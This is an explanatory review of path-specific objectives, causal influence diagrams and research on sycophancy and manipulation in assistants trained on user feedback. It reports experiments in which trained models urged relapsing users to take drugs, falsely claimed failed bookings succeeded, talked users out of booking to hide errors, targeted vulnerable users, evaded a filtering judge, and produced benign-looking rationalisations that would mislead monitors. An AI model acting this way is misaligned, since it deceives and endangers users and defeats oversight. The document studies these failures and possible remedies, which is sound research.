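# Applying path-specific objectives to conversational language-model assistants

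## What is a path-specific objective, and why consider one for a chat assistant?

A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts only the effects an action has on reward through chosen causal paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, counts the whole effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the idea for cases where an agent can raise its reward by interfering with something its designers would rather it left alone. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system that can score well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes.

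A conversational assistant, meaning a language model that answers people in dialogue as ChatGPT does, has much the same problem. If it is rewarded in training for good ratings, it can earn them by helping the user, such as by finding a bug, explaining a lease, or admitting that a business plan has a flaw. It can also earn them by manipulating the user with flattery or false confidence, or by leaving out bad news. Training based only on ratings will reinforce whichever behavior produced them. A path-specific objective would give credit only for the part of the rating that came from helping the user, provided someone can tell the two kinds of behavior apart and work out how much each contributed.

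### From ratings to training

Developers first train a network to predict text, then show it examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI wrote the account because an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts or sound judgment support. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably amplified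 the shift. The company began rolling the update back three days after launching it.

People can't rate every trial reply, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply, and use its scores instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a message, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for heart or no heart, and oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. They trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. The team then had a larger model write four candidate replies to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest, while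 separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weight on hearts, live users gave 28% more of them. The assistant's tone also became bubbly, and it began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the team optimized too hard for the heart score.

Hearts and thumbs are examples of user feedback, which means the ratings, reactions or later behaviour of the people who use an assistant, as opposed to judgments by paid annotators. Companies now also train on many other kinds of data, including synthetic data generated from written statements of how a model should behave, but according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback still plays a central role. The paper adds that most human preference datasets record what people like in the short term, which may differ from what serves them over time.

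Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system that maximises a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means it can. For an assistant, the source is a person, and some people are "gameable users", who will give good feedback in response to harmful tactics.

The evidence on how often real ratings reward such means is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three datasets of human preferences and found that the chosen reply was, on average, only slightly more agreeable than the rejected one. In the dataset with the largest gap, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the dataset with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference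 for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. However, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a marked potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The case for a path-specific objective requires only that some people sometimes rate a reply higher because of what it did to them, since optimisation can exploit those cases.

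### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

A causal influence diagram can be used to trace the route by which an agent got a reward. It is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its rewards, and the rest are everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces these diagrams with the example of a fitness app. The app's decision is how many calories to recommend, and its reward is the user's fitness. Fitness also depends on how active the user is, which the app cannot observe, so it relies on the step count from a tracker.

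A bare diagram of a chat has one decision, the reply, and one reward, the rating. Two chains of arrows join them:

- reply → solution to the user's problem → rating
- reply → user's mood → rating

The second chain gives the assistant what the literature calls an instrumental control incentive over the user's mood, here just a control incentive. An agent has one over a variable when changing that variable would help it gain reward. Everitt, Carey and three co-authors made this precise in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Take an agent that already follows its best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and note the reward it can expect. Then work out the expected reward again with one alteration: the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other action *a*, while everything else still responds to what the agent really did. If the two figures differ, some of the reward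 depends on the agent's effect on X. In symbols, the agent has a control incentive over X if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_a}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\,\right]$$

where π\* is the best policy, 𝒰 is total reward, and 𝒰 with the subscript X*ₐ* is total reward after the alteration. Both expectations take as given whatever the agent can observe.

You can check whether a control incentive is possible by looking at the diagram, without computing anything. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. In the post *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones cares about his grass and would control the weather if he could, but no arrows lead from his decision to the weather, so he has no control incentive over it. When there is such a path, the incentive exists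 for at least some ways of filling in the diagram's numbers, though it may be tiny.

The user's mood and beliefs both pass the test, and it is hard to see how they could fail it while users do the rating. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that people have to look at what a system did before they can evaluate it, and that whatever they look at can affect them. This holds for a single exchange, though the effect grows with longer ones. Giving the person a second AI system that points out errors and warns of manipulation may make manipulation harder, but it does not remove the diagram's path from behaviour through the person to the feedback.

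### Delicate state

An alternative is to correct the reward by penalising flattery and rewarding candour. Farquhar and colleagues start from situations where correcting the reward is hard. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of political beliefs, and even a person who thought there was one might not trust the designers of an AI system to write it down. Subtlety can have other sources, such as the law, which may forbid anyone to move an asset's price on purpose even though prices are easy to rank.

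The moods and opinions of someone talking to an assistant seem delicate in the same way. Factual beliefs are harder to classify, because a designer often knows which belief is better and wants the assistant to bring it about.

The third condition for making an agent safe by removing its incentive to influence a delicate state is that the state must also be *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives rough handling. Whether people are this stable is an empirical question. In the paper's simulation of a recommender system they were not, and users' tastes kept drifting after the incentive was removed.

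### The objective

Write *a* for the action under evaluation and *ā* for a default action, the reference against which to measure it. Write **Z** for the delicate state, and **Z***ā* for the value that state would have taken if the agent had chosen the default. The path-specific objective is then

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) \;=\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon)$$

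The left side is the score that training assigns to action *a*. G′ is the causal diagram after the designers delete every arrow through which the action could reach the delicate state, directly or indirectly. The agent will follow policy π at later steps. The symbol ε stands for all the chance factors, which are the same on both sides, so the comparison concerns the same person on the same day. The right side is the total reward that would follow if the agent took action *a* while the delicate state behaved as though the agent had taken *ā*.

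The equation holds up to a constant, because an effect is a difference and the equation doesn't subtract the reward expected under the default action. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best. By the graphical test, the agent now has no control incentive over **Z**, because G′ contains no path from the action to **Z**.

For an assistant, *ā* is a default reply, and **Z***ā* is the state the user would have been in had the assistant given that reply. The user in that state is called the counterfactual user. A candidate reply's score is the rating the counterfactual user would give it.

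Suppose a user asks for help with a broken spreadsheet, and the default reply is a civil one that leaves their mood unchanged. Suppose also that a correct fix has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, and that adding praise for how cleverly the user laid out the sheet raises this to 80% by cheering them up. Ordinary training will therefore push towards praise. The path-specific objective scores both replies at 60%, because it calculates the chance of a thumbs-up as if the user were in the mood the default reply would have left them in. Praise without a fix might earn a thumbs-up half the time in practice, but it would score close to zero under this objective.

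Farquhar and colleagues use an example without language, in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, it arrives too late and gets a small reward. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
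| Take the long way | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | the person goes into the river; reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges first and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and the default is that the person stays on the path. Its calculation therefore keeps the person there even after barging, so the short way still yields 0 and the long way is the best choice at 1. The agent walks round and finds its ice cream melted. It collects less reward than it could have, as intended, because the designers never thought the reward captured everything they cared about. As a check, Farquhar and colleagues also computed each agent's score with a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores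 −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. The path-specific agent behaved correctly without anyone writing down the penalty, which matters because nobody could write one down for a truly subtle state.

The agent still responds to the person's situation. If the person falls into the river for some unrelated reason, the calculation starts from this new situation and the agent takes the short way. The paper treats this responsiveness as desirable in many cases, and for an assistant it surely is, since a user who arrives upset should get a reply that suits their mood. But the assistant gains nothing from having made the user upset or, less comfortably, from having calmed them down.

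### Choosing the default

The effect depends on **Z***ā*, which nobody can observe because the agent did *a* instead of *ā*. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot identify the effect over more than one step, and they suggest three ways to fill in the missing value.

The most principled way to set the default is to take it from a trusted policy and work out how the delicate state would have developed under that policy. For an assistant, the trusted policy could be an older or blander model, and the default would be what the user would be feeling and thinking now if that model had answered. The method is only as accurate as its simulation, which in this case has to include a person.

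If that isn't possible, a designer can assume a natural drift, which is a rule for how the state tends to change from one step to the next. For example, the designer might assume that a user's annoyance fades slowly over a session whatever the assistant writes.

The crudest option is to freeze the state at its starting value. This requires only a record of that value and some confidence that the state would have changed little. It works well in the ice-cream example. In a conversation, it means scoring each reply as if it had left the user's mood or beliefs unchanged. If beliefs are on the excluded list, a reply that taught the user something gets no credit for anything that knowledge led to.

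For all three options, the imputed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent took, because that dependence would restore the deleted path. In the extreme case, where the designer imputes the value that actually resulted, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The 2022 paper named the idea, gave it a general form, and showed that several earlier proposals were special cases. Taylor, who credits the original idea to Chris Olah, had formalised a one-step version in 2016 in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The example was an AI that maximises its reward signal while disregarding any effect that runs through the source code of the program that computes the reward, so it has no reason to rewrite that code. *Agent Incentives* had proposed something similar for recommender systems, rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model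 of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks, which amounts to freezing the starting state.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) points out a problem with that last proposal. Developers commonly obtain a model of the user by fitting it to past clicks, so its predictions still depend on how people react to the content a recommender shows them, which is the influence the redesign was meant to remove. The same worry applies to chat, even when the reward model stays fixed while the assistant trains, as Meta's does, and no live user's mood enters the calculation. The path through the user remains because the reward model learned from the ratings of people who had read the replies and responded to them emotionally. If charm raised those ratings, the reward model will score charming replies higher, and the assistant will be trained to produce them.

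### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

There is a more familiar way to protect something from an agent, which is to fine the agent for changing it. An impact penalty of this kind replaces the reward R with something like

$$R - \lambda\, d(\mathbf{Z}_a, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a})$$

where *d* measures how far the delicate state has moved from where it would have been under the default action, and λ sets the size of the fine. Both methods need the same counterfactual, **Z***ā*. The penalty compares the real state with it, whereas the path-specific objective puts it in the real state's place.

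Ward and colleagues distinguish an agent with an impact penalty, which tries not to influence the user, from one with a path-specific objective, which does not try to influence the user at all. Here, an agent "tries" to influence something if it has a control incentive over it and does influence it. By that definition, the penalised agent is still trying. Its reward depends on the user's state, partly through the penalty, so it has a reason to manage that state. Ward and colleagues point out that if a user begins to develop an interest they would not have developed under the default, the penalised agent does better by preventing it. An assistant with a large enough λ would therefore have a reason to talk people out of changing their minds. The path-specific agent has no incentive to encourage or prevent such changes. It also does nothing to stop changes that arise as a by-product, such as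 an echo chamber that forms because a recommender keeps serving people what they already like.

This kind of indifference has a drawback when the agent's job is to communicate. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives on two small signalling games. In the first, a player who is usually strong but occasionally weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. Without a path-specific objective, the player learned to defend every time, bluffing when it was weak. When the researchers cut the link from the player's move to the opponent's decision during training, the player had nothing to gain by bluffing and learned the honest policy.

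In the second game, one player knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The first player earns something when the bet is right, but could sometimes earn more by misleading the other. The first player can only earn through the other's decision, so when training cut that link, the first player learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way will not deceive a person, but will not teach, persuade or coordinate with one either. A chat assistant is often in a similar position, since most of the good it does comes from changing what somebody believes.

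## What do assistants learn when they are trained on user feedback?

A causal diagram can show that an assistant would gain by managing its user's mood or beliefs, but not that it will learn how during training. An assistant that starts out careful may never produce a manipulative reply for training to reinforce. Williams and colleagues tested this by training several models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, and found that starting out careful gave very little protection.

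### Training on simulated thumbs

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated every reply from 1 to 10. The team treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

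The learning method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples marked good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users. It has no special way of finding manipulative tactics, so new behaviour comes only from randomness in the model's replies. At the start, almost all of those replies were harmless, with some exceptions in one setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues expect the same from any method because they think the feedback is at fault. A simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations produced similar results more slowly.

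Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings, which differ in how a harmful reply can earn a good rating. In the therapy setting, the user describes a temptation and likes replies that support it. A chef who promised to stay off heroin after an overdose asks about taking a small hit before a food critic's visit, and the trained model calls it a great idea. A pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The model praises the plan and tells her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

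In the booking setting, the assistant tries to reserve a flight, a hotel room or a table, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The trained model often says the booking went through, even when the error message includes an instruction not to give false information. At other times it carries on as though it had never tried to book, or starts questioning whether the trip is a good idea.

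Users in the advice setting are undecided about doing something harmful. One, for example, is tempted to skip a day of the medication that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. The simulation estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply, and users who do go ahead come back pleased and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful step. This is the clearest control incentive of the four, because the assistant's replies influence what users do and it is rewarded through the higher ratings they give afterward.

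The politics setting required the least learning because Llama already tended to agree with the user's politics. Training strengthened this tendency until the model endorsed even the most extreme views. When a user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary, the trained model offered Stalin as an example of a leader who got results.

Harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to Llama. Some of it also carried over between settings. A model trained only on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

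### Two users in a hundred

Every simulated user in these runs was gameable. That is a fair assumption for bookings, where users can't see the hidden error, but a poor one for therapy, where many people would rate an honest warning above encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into gameable users, who reward validation, and others, who reward appropriate advice. The model also saw notes on each user, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

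When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm among them and treated the other 98% properly. In one example, a man called Mateo writes that he shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the same message came with notes describing him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

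Reward maximisation predicts this. A model that encouraged every user would lose ratings from 98% of them, and one that encouraged nobody would lose ratings from the other 2%. A model therefore gets the most reward by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2%.

The model can learn to target gameable users without being told that they are gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues wrote notes that differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more cautious. In another run, the researchers removed the notes and gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model had to guess from the user's second message. It guessed imperfectly, and 75%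 of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

Deleting an assistant's memory would therefore make its targeting of users less precise, but wouldn't end it. The assistant could still exploit weaknesses that everyone shares. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll points out that developers can't hide such weaknesses from the model, because the feedback itself reveals them. Feedback from paid annotators is somewhat safer, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and so can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

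### What failed to stop it

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This data made up as much as 75% of the total, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

The researchers were more hopeful about filtering the training data, since an outside judge should easily see that a conversation is a bad training example if the assistant recommends heroin and gets a thumbs up. They had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

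In the booking setting, the model trained with the filter stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to deceive users by talking them out of booking. For example, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but worries about reading subtitles. After ordinary feedback training, the model invents ticket details. After training with the filter, it agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a short film or a trailer first. The advice sounds considerate, but the user never learns that the booking system failed. The model learned this behavior even though the judge could see the error and its instructions explicitly counted hiding errors from the user as deception.

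In the booking and advice settings, the filter failed because the judge missed much of the subtle steering, which stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because a detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive, which then produces another form that is harder to see.

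That is an argument for changing the incentive, as a path-specific objective tries to do, though Williams and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They mention Farquhar and colleagues' proposal as a possible remedy, but doubt that any of the remedies they mention is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

Standard tests would not have revealed the harm either, because training that harms only a few users barely changes an average over general-purpose questions. On two tests of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the original Llama scored 0.14 and 0.31, and on a test of toxic language it scored 0.12. The model that targeted 2% of its therapy users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. The therapy model with safety data mixed into its training scored better than the original, at 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, but still encouraged harm. Some of the models trained entirely on gameable users did worse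 on the first sycophancy test, scoring 0.21 for therapy and 0.23 for politics.

### How the models justified the harm

Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, which it had never done in training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. One simulated user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because of exhaustion. The model wrote that a therapist has a duty to help Pedro feel worthy and hopeful, that the drug was the way to do it, and that the reply should leave out the harms.

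The researchers then made this excuse as hard to use as they could. They wrote notes on a user who had never taken the drug, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In some of these it wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in one it misread the notes to mean that he would die without the drug. But when the researchers asked the model whether recommending drugs is ever excusable, it answered no.

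Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They are cautious about what it shows, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. They also used an extreme prompt that repeatedly pressed the model for its deeper motives, since milder prompts got vague answers. Even so, someone who monitored such a model for malicious intentions would mostly find kind ones.

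### How much simulated users can show

The weak point of the study is that the researchers built the gameable users themselves. In the overspending conversations, for example, they instructed the simulator that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, harmful choices always turned out pleasantly in the short term, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how many real users are gameable, or how strongly their ratings would favour a harmful reply.

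Williams and colleagues reply that their case doesn't depend on typical users behaving this way. If a small minority gives such feedback, the 2% result suggests that an assistant can learn to single them out. This seems right, provided that the assistant can recognise the minority from what it sees and that they leave enough ratings for it to learn the pattern. Recognition matters because the expected reward for a harmful reply to an unidentified user depends on how common gameable users are. If they are rare and look like everyone else, encouraging harm lowers the expected reward.

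The study may also understate the problem. Its conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm. Better methods for training on long conversations would give an assistant more opportunity to influence someone. Williams and colleagues judged that repeatedly deploying these models to real people would be costly and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

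### What real users taught

Meta's training on hearts used the reactions of real people, and the results were milder. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on the predicted chance of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. Hearts are rare, so these gains amount to only about 100 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the 0.1 weight and 16% with the 0.3 weight.

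The assistant learned to say goodbye more often because, in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the middle version's and 2.8% of the strongest version's. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so some of that link probably reflects when they give hearts rather than why. A reward model that only predicts hearts can't separate the two. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the strongest one repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

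Han and colleagues report nothing like the lies and dangerous encouragement seen in the simulations. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety probably helped. But they looked for changes by reading samples and running a sentiment classifier, and they acknowledge that this lacks the coverage to catch finer changes. It could easily miss behaviour aimed at a few users. The heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's feelings are most likely to decide the rating.

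OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went more badly wrong and reached many more people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published three days later, OpenAI said that the assistant had flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

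By that account, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company can't say how much the thumbs signal contributed, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of users, so the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than a controlled comparison would be. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

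The failure of the checks is better documented. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to please users will do well on that measure, so the trial missed the same problem that the training signal had missed. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the trial results look good.

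### Why optimisation amplifies flattery

Models can pick up some flattery from the text they learn from, before any feedback training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), give an exact condition under which optimisation adds to it. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and define sycophancy as endorsing that belief. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let *r* be the reply's learned reward.

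Feedback training usually maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started, the base model. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard the training optimises. The average of *A* after training is therefore the base model's average of *A*·e^(βr) divided by its average of e^(βr). Subtracting the original average of *A* gives

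$$\Pr_{\text{trained}}(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Training makes the assistant more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βr) across the base model's possible replies. With light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. With strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring replies dominate, so comparing averages can give the wrong direction.

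Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time. In one hypothetical case, every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0. In another, every correction gets 1, while a tenth of the agreeing replies are charming enough to get 4 and the rest get 0. In the second case, corrections have an average reward of 1, compared with 0.4 for agreeing replies.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of agreeing replies, first case | Share of agreeing replies, second case |
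|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% |

In the second case, the assistant becomes slightly more honest with a little optimisation but starts flattering users with a lot. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only a lightly trained model, would wrongly expect more optimisation to make the assistant more honest.

The effect also depends on the base model's confidence. If it had agreed just 1% of the time in the first case, training at β = 1 would have raised the figure to less than 3%. When a model already knows the answer and sticks to it, there is little agreement for optimisation to amplify. A similar rule holds when a developer draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, as Meta did with its four candidates.

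### How raters' bias enters the reward

The reward comes from people's choices between replies. A standard reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_0))}}$$

The formula can be inverted to give the difference in reward from the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1−P)). For each pair of one agreeing reply and one correction, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing reply, then average these across all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the raters' bias toward agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

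Even a modest bias among raters can make an assistant agree more often. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every such pair, the log-odds are about 0.41, and so is the gap in reward. In the example above, that would raise agreement from 30% to 39% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 5. The effect also depends on how strongly raters prefer or reject each agreeing reply. If they choose nine agreeing replies in ten 60% of the time, but reject the tenth 99% of the time, the average log-odds fall just below zero because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

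This bias favours agreement with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Raters may prefer replies that agree with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next, so a dataset that balances the two sides can still teach a reward model to score agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, user feedback is especially prone to the bias, because the person who presses thumbs up nearly always wrote the prompt.

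One study tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. The researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write many replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the winning reply more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest, which were the majority.

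### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary result of feedback training, among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. The answer is to train as usual after subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

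$$\lambda^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing replies, and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the first invented case, the penalty is 1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. In the second, it is zero at β = 0.1, when training is already reducing sycophancy, and 0.85 at β = 1. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single value for all prompts with false beliefs, which limits sycophancy on average.

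The result is a proof about idealised training, and Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty. They do cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. In their proof, the penalty only returns the rate of agreement to the base model's level, so an assistant that flattered people 30% of the time before feedback training would still do so 30% of the time afterwards.

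A penalty on agreement is hard to apply because it needs a detector to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which replies endorse it, and a reply can endorse a belief by omission. Training against an imperfect detector rewards whatever the detector misses, much as the booking assistant learned to evade its judge. The penalty also doesn't cover other ways of pleasing a user. The user who asked for a festival pass held no false belief for the assistant to endorse. The assistant created one or steered the user away, and the penalty would not have applied to either response.

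### From preference data to the user's profile

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, rater bias is decisive, while the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined showed only a weak average preference for agreement. The two findings are compatible because the average hides large differences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on pairs of replies. For moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the reply they chose was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries to capture differing values, the margin for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points. The direction of the bias can depend on who the raters are and what they think they are rating.

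Harmless preferences can also cause problems. Raters are right to reward a model for agreeing with users who are correct, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the model may learn more broadly that agreement is rewarded. The mathematics above omits this effect because it assumes a reward model with unlimited data that can evaluate each prompt separately.

Many developers now replace human raters with a language model that judges replies against written criteria, but this doesn't automatically reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write such criteria for 20 admirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one small Llama model on these criteria and another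 on criteria that played the value down. For all 20 values, the first model agreed inappropriately more often than the second. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

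A larger effect appeared without further training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a single message that invited inappropriate agreement, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. A long earlier conversation about a person's life raised the rate by about 2 points, even when that person wasn't the user, while a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

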